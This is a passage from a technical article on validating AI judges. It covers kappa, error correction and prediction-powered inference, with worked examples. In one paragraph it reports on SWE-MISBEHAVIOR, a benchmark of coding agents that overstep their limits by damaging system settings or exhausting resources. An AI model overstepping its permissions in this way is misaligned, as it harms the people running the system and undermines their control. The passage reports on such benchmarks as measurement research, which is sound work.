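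Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Using better models for both the judge and the system should reduce errors, but a larger share of those that remain may be common to both.

### What a panel from several families can fix

The usual remedy is to use a judge from another model family, or to have judges from several families vote. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family for evaluation, or excluding the vote of any judge related to the system under test. These measures should help most when each family has its own biases. It is also encouraging that the best judges' errors overlapped little in RuVerBench.

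Pombal and colleagues tested a panel made up of the largest judge from each of five families. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's code was 20.15 when GPT-5 judged it and 4.18 when the panel did. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, where self-preference was smaller to begin with, the ratio fell for three of the five models and hardly changed for the other two, and none of the changes was statistically reliable.

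The panel still accepted GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so at least two other judges must have accepted each of those failures, and GPT-5's self-preference alone can't explain the gap. Either its errors were hard for everyone to spot, or the judges tended to miss the same kinds of errors.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether the panel's members shared errors by looking at criteria that all 12 models had failed. The correct verdict on each is "not satisfied", so judges that pass the same item are making the same mistake. They measured this overlap with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but works for more than two graders. Alpha was 0.31 on IFEval, from only 60 items, and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench, from 1,850. The judges were far from identical, but they made the same mistakes more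 often than would happen by chance.

Even a modest overlap in the defects that judges miss limits how much majority voting can help. Suppose each of five judges misses 20% of defects. If they err independently, the majority misses only 5.8%. Now suppose all five miss the same 10% of defects and their other errors are independent. Each judge still misses 20%, but the majority misses 11%. Adding more judges that also miss those shared defects can bring the majority's miss rate close to 10%, but not below it.

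It is not clear how to choose the best panel. Pombal and colleagues say the accuracy of the members matters most and the diversity of model families matters less. However, the analysis they cite predicts the average self-preference of the individual members, not that of the panel as a whole, and in that analysis more accurate judges showed more self-preference. A developer is better off testing the actual panel on outputs with known defects than assuming that judges from five different families are independent.

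Disagreement among judges is still useful. Pombal and colleagues found that removing criteria on which the judges often disagreed reduced self-preference, so a split vote is a good reason to send an output to a person. A unanimous vote doesn't show that an output is correct, because judges also agree when they all miss the same defect. In search evaluation, Meng and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Fröbe and colleagues whose title reports that model assessors "Agree With One Another More Than With Human Assessors". A developer who took the models' agreement as proof that they were right would conclude that the human assessors were mistaken.

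In the SQLite example, five judges from five companies might all detect that SERIAL doesn't number the rows, or all fail to detect it. If they all approve the migration, their votes alone don't show whether the approval is correct. Running the migration and inserting a row would show whether the column stays empty.

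## Measuring agreement between the judge and people

Running the migration shows whether the SERIAL column stays empty, but most judgments of meaning can't be tested this way, so developers compare the judge's verdicts with people's. When the two mostly agree, papers often call the judge "validated". That claim applies only to the model, prompt, criterion and kind of output tested, and to the people whose verdicts were used for comparison. It also needs a standard for how much agreement is enough, since agreement high enough for ranking ten chatbots may be far too low for approving a database migration.

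Comparing judges with one another cannot replace comparing them with people. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screened five judges for an AI dental hygiene tutor before any expert had graded its answers. On six of seven measures, they found no detectable difference between how closely two of the local judges matched the commercial judges and how closely the commercial judges matched each other. But one commercial judge reported hallucinations that no other judge found, and without expert labels, nobody can tell whether it was right. DeShong and colleagues present the screening as preparation for expert grading, which they have not yet done.

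### Calculating kappa

Khan's check of S-Bus's document-use rubric shows how to calculate agreement and how much the result depends on which items count. In one experiment, the agents listed the documents they had used at each step. Khan drew 400 pairs of a step and a document, and a model judge and one human annotator decided whether the document had supplied something the agent's change needed. Both gave a clear yes or no on 93 pairs:

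| | Other grader: yes | Other grader: no |
|---|---|---|
| One grader: yes | 33 | 0 |
| One grader: no | 3 | 57 |

They agreed on 90 of the 93, so the observed agreement is $P_o = 90/93 = 0.968$. Cohen's kappa compares this with $P_e$, the agreement expected if each grader had given the same number of yeses and noes but had assigned them at random. One grader said yes 33 times and the other 36 times, so

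$$P_e = \frac{33}{93}\times\frac{36}{93} + \frac{60}{93}\times\frac{57}{93} = 0.137 + 0.395 = 0.533$$

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.968 - 0.533}{1 - 0.533} = 0.93$$

The two graders would have agreed on about 53% of the pairs by chance, and their actual agreement was 93% of the way from that level to perfect agreement. With only 93 pairs, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 93% figure is 85% to 100%.

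### The items that the best figure leaves out

Those 93 pairs are less than a quarter of the sample. On all 400, with "unclear" as a third answer, raw agreement was 85.8% and kappa was 0.69. That works out to 343 pairs on which the graders agreed, 90 with a clear yes or no and 253 that both marked as unclear. Of the 57 disagreements, 3 were between a yes and a no, and in the other 54 only one grader gave a clear answer.

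Leaving out the 253 pairs is defensible because neither grader reached a verdict on them. The 54 matter more because only one grader gave a clear answer. At least one grader gave a clear answer on 147 pairs, and the two gave the same clear answer on 90 of them, or 61%. The figure of 0.93 therefore describes how well the judge matches a person when both give a clear answer. A developer using the judge on new outputs won't know in advance which ones a person would answer clearly.

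The "unclear" answers are also odd because the rubric Khan published allows only yes or no, and graders must answer no unless they can quote words from the document that the change depends on. Khan traces much of the disagreement to the rubric's second step, where graders decide whether the change needed information, such as the structure of a table, that only this document could supply. That is hard to decide when the documents contain plans in ordinary English instead of code.

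The excluded items also affected Khan's estimate of how often agents claim to have used documents they didn't need. The judge marked 32% of the claims as unfounded, while the annotator marked 49%. Three disagreements among the 93 clear pairs can hardly produce a gap of that size, so most of it probably comes from the other 307. Khan reports both percentages, but a reader who saw only the kappa of 0.93 would not expect them to be so far apart.

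GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a kappa of only 0.46 with each other on these pairs, so the measured agreement with the annotator applies only to the main judge. A developer who switched to the other model would need to repeat the human check.

### Why validation doesn't transfer between criteria

The document-use rubric covers one document and one change, and a grader can decide many cases by finding the right passage. S-Bus's coherence judge has to compare four finished documents. A high kappa on the document-use task is therefore no evidence that the coherence judge agrees with people, which nobody has checked.

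Agreement can differ this much between criteria in a single rubric. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The seven criteria included whether the reply validated a delusion and whether it failed to refer the user to help. The judges' overall kappas against a consensus of human raters were 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, but kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A reader who saw only the overall kappa would overestimate agreement on the weakest criterion, which might matter most for a patient's safety.

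### High and low agreement in practice

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* reports some of the more encouraging results. Its judge, GPT-4.1, checked agents against short grading notes such as "Agent should enable Wifi", which leave little to interpret. Kappa between the judge and human labels was 0.84 and 0.92 on two sets of tasks done by a GPT-5 agent. With three other agents, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, and the two lowest values, 0.71 and 0.60, came from the agent that also ran on GPT-4.1.

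This might be self-preference, but each check covered only 27 to 42 grading notes, and the GPT-4.1 agent failed few of them. If people fail 4 of 40 notes and the judge fails 5, just three disagreements bring kappa down to 0.625. The study also let people answer "ambiguous" and counted those answers as agreement with the judge, which can only have raised the figures. S-Bus's strict count excluded ambiguous items, so neither approach shows how well the judge handles them.

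Agreement was much lower for a chatbot that answers students' questions about deferring exams. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, had three people and GPT-5.4 score its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2. Groundedness meant that the chatbot's policy documents supported the answer, and correctness meant that the answer was accurate. The team used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two scores are close, and repeated the comparison with a less compressed version of the same small model:

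| | People with one another | Judge with people, deployed chatbot | Judge with people, full-precision version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Correctness | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

For groundedness, the average scores were almost identical, at 1.632 from the people and 1.667 from the judge, but kappa was low. Averages can match when individual verdicts don't. If a person scores two answers 0 and 2 and the judge scores them 2 and 0, both averages are 1, but both of the judge's verdicts are wrong. A developer who compared only the averages would have wrongly concluded that the judge worked very well. Disagreement among people can't explain the low kappa, because the three raters agreed closely on groundedness.

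Kappa for correctness differed by 0.32 between the two versions of the chatbot, even though the judge, rubric and questions were the same. The judge matched the human consensus on 18 of 43 answers from the deployed version and 30 of 43 from the full-precision version. Farinas and colleagues can't say whether compression caused this, since the two versions also ran on different services and different code. But the result shows that kappa depends on the outputs as well as on the judge. People's average score for correctness was 1.240 for the deployed version and 1.434 for the full-precision version, while the judge's scores improved much less. A university that relied on the judge would have underestimated how much correctness it lost by deploying the cheaper setup.

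The verbal labels that papers give these numbers add little. Many papers use Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, on which Khan's 0.93 is "almost perfect". Farinas and colleagues call 0.400 "moderate" and 0.389 "fair", although they rightly treat the two results as equivalent.

A judge can also be very repeatable and still agree poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers from 0 to 100 three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores' correlations with the average of nine human annotators were only 0.275 and 0.340. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average. A correlation would not show this, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

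The nine annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so inconsistency among them is not an obvious explanation for their poor agreement with the judges. That correlation is remarkably high for independent scores out of 100 on tasks that include writing, which raises the question of how separately the annotators worked. Both judges are small and dated, and the answers came from GPT-2, which is much weaker still, so the judges' correlations with people provide little evidence about current leading models.

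### Rare defects and easy items

Kappa behaves strangely when almost every item deserves the same verdict. Suppose a person and a judge each review 100 runs by a coding agent. The person flags two violations, the judge flags two different ones, and they agree that the other 96 runs are fine. Raw agreement is 96%, but

$$P_e = 0.98^2 + 0.02^2 = 0.961, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.960 - 0.961}{1 - 0.961} \approx -0.02$$

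When one label is rare, kappa can be low even though graders agree on nearly all items. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, after work by Feinstein and Cicchetti in 1990. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with people on whether agents had violated the rules for reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rarer violations, damage to the system's settings and exhaustion of its resources. The paper attributes the low values to the paradox, since the graders agreed on nearly all items.

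That explanation is arithmetically correct, but it understates the judge's errors. With two possible verdicts, kappa is negative only if the number of shared yeses times the number of shared noes is less than the number of one kind of disagreement times the number of the other. With 96 shared noes and two disagreements of each kind, a single violation flagged by both graders would have made kappa positive. A negative kappa on a rare defect therefore usually means that the judge and the person did not agree on even one instance of the defect. If the person was right, the judge's recall was zero, so the 96% agreement is misleading.

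*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because its validation sets are deliberately unbalanced, and instead reports raw agreement and two alternative coefficients. One of them, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa), equals $2P_o - 1$ when there are two verdicts. It would give the judge in the example 0.92, even though that judge found neither of the violations the person found. When defects are rare, precision, recall and the number of real defects in the sample are more informative. If a random sample contains only two real defects, the developer needs to add more by searching the logs or planting them.

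Sometimes kappa is low only because the ratings in the sample vary too little. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, the graders gave identical ratings for form 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the summaries received the same rating. The sample of 28 contained hardly any badly formed summaries, so it can't show whether the judge would recognise one.

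Large benchmarks have the same problem in a milder form. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 of their judges, so "85% agreement" corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. On RewardBench, the average gap was only 10 points. They attribute the MT-Bench gap to balanced labels, but unbalanced labels seem to be the cause. If two labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. A kappa of 0.48 implies chance agreement of about 71%, which requires one label to be much more common than the other.

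Kappas from different studies are therefore hard to compare. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and experts across ten studies, but 0.78 isn't a sensible target because those studies had different tasks and different mixtures of good and bad outputs. One study in the review had 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59.

Kappa also doesn't correct for easy items. If most of the bad outputs in a set are obviously bad, or if surface features predict the labels, as they do in several public datasets, a judge can get a high kappa even if it has little ability to assess correctness. Reporting agreement separately for easy and difficult items would help, provided someone sorts them before seeing the judge's verdicts.

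### Items with more than one defensible answer

All these measures assume that each item has one right verdict. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study "indeterminate" tasks, where items may have no single right verdict because the criterion is ambiguous or people disagree for good reasons. For example, whether a comment is toxic may depend on the reader's culture.

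Most validation studies make each rater choose one answer and then treat the majority's choice as correct. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. Take two comments that raters must label "toxic" or "not toxic", and suppose that raters who find both labels reasonable choose between them at random:

| What raters think | First comment | Second comment |
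|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 30% | 0% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 70% | 40% |
| Both are reasonable | 0% | 60% |
| Share who choose "toxic" if they must pick one | 30% | 30% |

In general, if $\theta_T$ is the share of raters who accept only "toxic", $\theta_B$ the share who accept both labels, and $f$ the probability that someone in the second group chooses "toxic", then

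$$\Pr(\text{chooses "toxic"}) = \theta_T + f\,\theta_B$$

The same 30% can come from very different opinions. A website's moderators might want to hide any comment that at least half of its readers could reasonably call toxic. They would hide the second comment and keep the first, but they couldn't distinguish the two using the usual labels.

This can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Suppose people usually pick "not toxic" when they find a comment borderline, while one judge identifies the same comments as borderline but labels them "toxic". Its verdicts will often conflict with the majority labels, and a judge that never identifies comments as borderline may match those labels better. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models on a public set of online comments. The judge that the usual method selected performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

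Toxicity is more open to interpretation than most questions about an agent's work. Whether a migration script is written for SQLite, for example, has one correct answer. Coherence is less clear-cut, because a rubric may not say whether duplicated work counts as incoherent. A developer can state in the rubric how to treat repetition, or can let graders select both answers and count the judge as right if it gives either.

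Guerdan and colleagues also suggest the simpler remedy of adding a "maybe" option for cases where both answers are reasonable. This option should be separate from "not enough information", because "maybe" cases call for a better definition and the others call for more evidence. The 253 pairs that both graders marked as unclear in Khan's study could be of either kind.

### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

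Kappa has no built-in threshold for acceptable agreement. If a judge and a person reach a kappa of 0.60, a developer needs to know whether two people would agree more. A study with one annotator can't show this, or whether the judge or the person is wrong when they disagree.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a yes-or-no decision. Their test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items, and works as follows:

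1. Set aside one annotator, $j$.
2. For each item, measure how well the judge's answer matches those of the remaining annotators, and how well $j$'s answer matches them.
3. Calculate $\rho_j^f$, the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as $j$ does, and $\rho_j^h$, the share on which $j$ matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether $\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the fact that the judge is cheaper.
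5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge and Anna tie on 80, the judge is closer to the other annotators on 9, and Anna is closer on 11. Then $\rho^f = 0.89$, $\rho^h = 0.91$, and the difference is 0.02. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.10, the p-value is about 0.04, which would normally count as significant but is above the 0.027 threshold required after correcting for three annotators. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.15, the p-value is about 0.002, well below the threshold, so the judge beats Anna. The choice of $\varepsilon$ can therefore decide the result, so a developer should set it before looking at the data. Because $\varepsilon$ is a margin in the judge's favor, a judge can also pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces.

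Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of them. This is encouraging, but the correction accounts only for the number of annotators, not the number of judges tried. A developer who tries many combinations and keeps one that passes should test it again on new items.

The basic test can also approve a judge that misses every rare defect. Suppose that 4 of 100 outputs have a defect, all three annotators find all four, and the judge finds none. The judge ties with each annotator on 96 items and loses on 4, a difference of 0.04. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.10, the p-value is about 0.0015, so the judge qualifies to replace the annotators. Calderon and colleagues provide a modified version for unbalanced labels, which anyone looking for uncommon errors should use.

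The test compares the judge with the group, so it can't detect mistakes that the whole group makes. It is also easier to pass when the annotators disagree a great deal. The test shows whether the judge is an acceptable substitute for one more annotator of the same kind, which is useful only if those annotators are good at the task.

In many projects, no single set of people labels every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to such projects. It repeatedly draws a panel of several human labels for each item, forms a second panel by replacing one of those labels with the judge's, and measures agreement within each panel. The judge passes if the mixed panel's agreement is not meaningfully lower than the all-human panel's. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

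### Reliability statistics that don't need labels

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers assess judges with statistics that require only the judge's verdicts. These statistics come from classical test theory, which psychologists developed to study exams. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that several of them depend as much on the answers and the checklist as on the judge.

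Zhu constructed 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten facts that were either present or absent by design, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them, and 180 of its responses were usable. Zhu then calculated each statistic twice, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the correct ones. Where a result depends on how many facts an answer needs in order to pass, the table gives the range for pass marks from four to seven:

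| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 (Kuder–Richardson coefficient) | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.52–0.74 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.75–0.88 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that are right | 0.90–0.96 | 1 |

KR-20 measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. One form of it depends only on the number of items $K$ and their average correlation $\bar\rho$:

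$$\frac{K\bar\rho}{1 + (K-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{10 \times 0.098}{1 + 9 \times 0.098} \approx 0.52$$

This formula has no term for the judge's accuracy. In Zhu's answers, the presence of one fact barely predicts the presence of another, so the coefficient is low even for a perfect grader. In a simulation with the judge's real error rate of 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A developer who took 0.52 as a sign of a poor judge would be mistaking a property of the test set for a fault in the judge.

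The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, although it looks like the probability of a correct decision. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is the probability that an answer's pass or fail result matches the one it would deserve on a much longer list of facts. That measure suits an exam board that might use different questions next year, but a developer checking a judge wants to know whether it applied the current checklist correctly.

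The study used one judge and artificial answers to only 13 questions, so its error rates won't apply to other settings. Its main argument doesn't depend on those rates, because a statistic on which a perfect grader scores 0.52 can't measure accuracy.

Zhu recommends reporting, for each line of the checklist, how often the judge accepts something wrong and rejects something right. Here the judge marked 10.4% of the absent facts as present and 0.1% of the present facts as absent, so almost all its errors made answers look better than they were. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the developer can rewrite those five first.

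## Correcting judge scores with a sample of human labels

On average, Zhu's judge credited each answer with 0.46 facts too many. A developer can estimate a judge's error rates from human labels for only some of the outputs, then use them to adjust its overall score. The adjustment doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong.

### From error rates to a corrected pass rate

Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, written $q_1$ below. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share of wrong outputs that it fails. If $\theta$ is the true share of correct outputs, the judge's observed pass rate is

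$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The sum adds the correct outputs that pass to the wrong outputs that slip through. Solving it for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 80% of an agent's outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. Then

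$$\theta = \frac{0.80 + 0.70 - 1}{0.95 + 0.70 - 1} = \frac{0.50}{0.65} = 76.9\%$$

Of 1,000 outputs, about 769 are correct, and the judge passes 731 of those. It also passes 69 of the 231 wrong ones, so it passes 800 in total.

The same judge would underrate a system that is right 95% of the time, scoring it at 91.8%, because there are few wrong outputs to wrongly accept and many correct ones to wrongly reject. The raw score is accurate only for a system that is right 85.7% of the time. Measured differences between systems are also only 65% of their true size, so a real improvement of ten points shows up as 6.5 points.

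### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

A smaller gap still has the right sign. But the sign can change if the judge's error rates differ between systems, as they may when it shares a model with one of them. In this example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both systems but accepts more of system B's mistakes:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 70% | 66% |
| Judge's specificity | 0.70 | 0.50 |
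| Correct outputs passed | 66.5% | 62.7% |
| Wrong outputs passed | 9.0% | 17.0% |
| Judge's score | 75.5% | 79.7% |

System B's true accuracy is four points lower than system A's, but its judge score is 4.2 points higher. Correcting each score with the judge's error rates on that system recovers the true accuracies, 70% for A and 66% for B. Correcting both with the error rates for A gives 70% and 76.5%, which widens B's false lead to 6.5 points. A shared correction applies the same formula to every score, so it can widen the gaps between scores but cannot change their order as long as $q_1 + q_0$ is above 1. A developer who wants to know whether the ranking is right needs human labels for both systems.

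*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that judge errors can also reverse an entire ranking of models on yes-or-no questions. Suppose the judge's answers serve as the answer key and are right on 80% of the questions. One model gets all of those questions right plus another 5% of the total, and a second gets them right plus another 10%. Their true accuracies are 85% and 90%, but each extra correct answer contradicts the key, so the first model scores 95% and the second 90%.

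### How certain the corrected score is

The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}$$

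where $n$ is the number of judge verdicts, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled outputs that people found wrong and correct.

With 1,000 verdicts and 100 labelled outputs of each kind, the corrected score of 76.9% has a margin of error of 7.1 points, giving an interval of about 70% to 84%. The raw verdicts alone would give a much narrower interval, from 77.5% to 82.5%, but it excludes the true value. Running the judge on an unlimited number of outputs would reduce the corrected score's margin only to 6.0 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

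Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than ten points. The corrected pass rate in that example is zero, so the interval can't extend below it. The judge in the worked example would need nearly 290 labels for an interval that narrow.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't when several verdicts concern the same task. Zhu's estimate of the judge's false acceptance rate rests on about 800 missing facts, and treating them as independent would give an interval of roughly 8% to 13%. Zhu resampled whole questions instead, which widened the interval to 5.5% to 15.5%. For an agent, the equivalent is to resample whole tasks or trajectories.

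Correction can add more noise than it removes bias. Lee and colleagues ranked six older chatbots by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the human votes to estimate the judge's errors. They repeated this with 100 random splits of the data and counted how often the whole ranking matched the human one:

| Judge | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
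| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes used for correction | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already mostly right. Correcting it with a small number of human labels made it worse, but using four times as many improved it. When a corrected ranking differs from the raw one, developers should therefore check whether the intervals overlap before trusting either.

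### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the judge's average error directly. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the developer adds the average difference between the human and judge scores to the judge's average on the rest:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j - J_j)$$

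Here $J$ is the judge's score, $H$ is the human score, $N$ is the number of unlabelled outputs and $n$ is now the number of labelled ones. Suppose the judge passes 80% of the unlabelled outputs. In a labelled sample of 200, the judge passes 160 and people pass 154, because the judge accepts 14 wrong outputs and rejects 8 correct ones. The average difference between the human and judge scores is −6/200, or −3 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 77%. The method also works for ratings from 1 to 5, since it needs only a difference between two scores.

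A poor judge can make this estimate noisier than one based on the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight that depends on how closely the judge's scores track the human ones. A weight of zero leaves only the human average, and a weight of one gives the original method. In the worked example, the best weight is about 0.72.

The margins below are for that example, with 200 randomly chosen labels and unlimited judge verdicts:

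| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.3 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does slightly worse here than using the human labels alone. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards the finding that 154 of the 200 sampled outputs were correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that PPI++ also did better in the simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), especially with poor judges.

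Discarding that information allows the labels to come from an older collection with a different share of correct outputs, provided that the judge's error rates are the same. Lee and colleagues showed in a simulation that prediction-powered inference becomes biased with such labels. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice when people can label a fresh random sample from the system under test.

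*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) extends the method to common significance tests. It recommends choosing the outputs to label at random, aiming for at least 30 labels per system, and never using those labels to adjust the judge's prompt. A judge adjusted this way fits the labelled outputs better than the rest, so the correction comes out too small. Thirty labels is a minimum for the statistics to work properly, and the resulting interval can still be far too wide to support a decision.

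Judge scores still need correcting when agreement is high. In one condition of Arawjo's simulations of biased judges, Cohen's kappa was 0.81, but the test found a difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, when it should have done so 5% of the time. For ratings on a scale, the risk of these false positives was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This may be because a consistent judge's scores have little random noise to hide a small bias.

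Other methods relax some of the assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of outputs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers rankings where earlier votes determine which pair of models people compare next.

### When the error rates change

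It is tempting to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new agent. Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice biology questions, where an answer key gave the true accuracies. Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
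| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, $q_1 + q_0 - 1$, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong outputs equally often. Mistral's J was 0.382 on Qwen's answers but only 0.094 on Gemma's. The shared correction divided the raw gap, which was already wrong, by about 0.38, making it about 2.6 times as large. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but dividing by Gemma's J, which is near zero, made the interval too wide to use. PPI++ estimated the direction of the gap correctly but overstated its size, and its interval excluded the true value.

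Fiedler recommends comparing J between systems before sharing a correction, but warns that similar values don't prove that sharing is safe. One reason is that differences in sensitivity and specificity can cancel out in J. Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.95 and 0.70 for system A but 0.75 and 0.90 for system B. J is 0.65 for both. If system B is right 66% of the time, its raw score is 52.9%, and correcting that with system A's rates gives 35.2%. Developers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately between systems.

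A judge's error rates can change even if it treats every kind of trajectory the same way as before. Imagine that it catches 80% of failures in short trajectories and 40% in long ones. If three quarters of one agent's failures are short, the judge's specificity for that agent is 0.70. If only a quarter of another agent's failures are short, it is 0.50. These are the values that reversed the ranking of systems A and B. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) expresses this as a covariance:

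$$q_0^{\text{new}} - q_0^{\text{old}} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, t)$$

For each kind of trajectory, $t$ is the judge's specificity, and $w$ is that kind's share of the new agent's failures divided by its share of the old agent's failures. The covariance is taken over the old agent's failures, and in the example it is −0.20. A new mix of trajectories doesn't bias the correction if the judge is equally accurate on all of them. If it isn't, the developer can correct short and long trajectories separately and combine the results, but only after finding out that the judge's accuracy depends on length.

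Researchers sometimes have to assume that a judge's error rates on the labelled sample also hold for outputs unlike those in the sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide which of 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviewers were similar. Measured against human labels, the judge's sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94. The labelled set contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so the paper calls applying those rates to such pairs "a plausible but untested assumption". More labels from the same source wouldn't test that assumption. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the same point about its own correction, which had only 48 labels per condition and an interval that included zero. A larger sample would have narrowed the interval, but it wouldn't have shown that the error rates applied to the outputs of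 interest.

### How many labels a judge can save

The saving depends on $\rho$, the correlation between human and judge scores. With $n$ labels among $N$ judged outputs, Arawjo gives the effective number of labels as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

In the worked example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.47, so 200 human labels among 1,000 judged outputs give about the same precision as 320 human labels without the judge. Judging far more outputs would raise that number to at most about 376. Arawjo suggests aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and not using the judge if $\rho^2$ is below 0.2.

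Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge's ability to reduce human labeling is especially limited for the best systems. If a judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed for the same precision, however many outputs it grades. This holds for any unbiased method that takes a random sample and uses only the yes-or-no scores.

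For example, suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 outputs and a judge agrees with people on 90. At best, the judge fails all ten wrong outputs and ten correct ones, so half of the outputs it fails are correct. Each human label combined with the judge's scores is then worth 1.8 labels used alone. At worst, the judge passes everything. It still agrees with people on 90 outputs, but its scores don't reduce the number of human labels needed.

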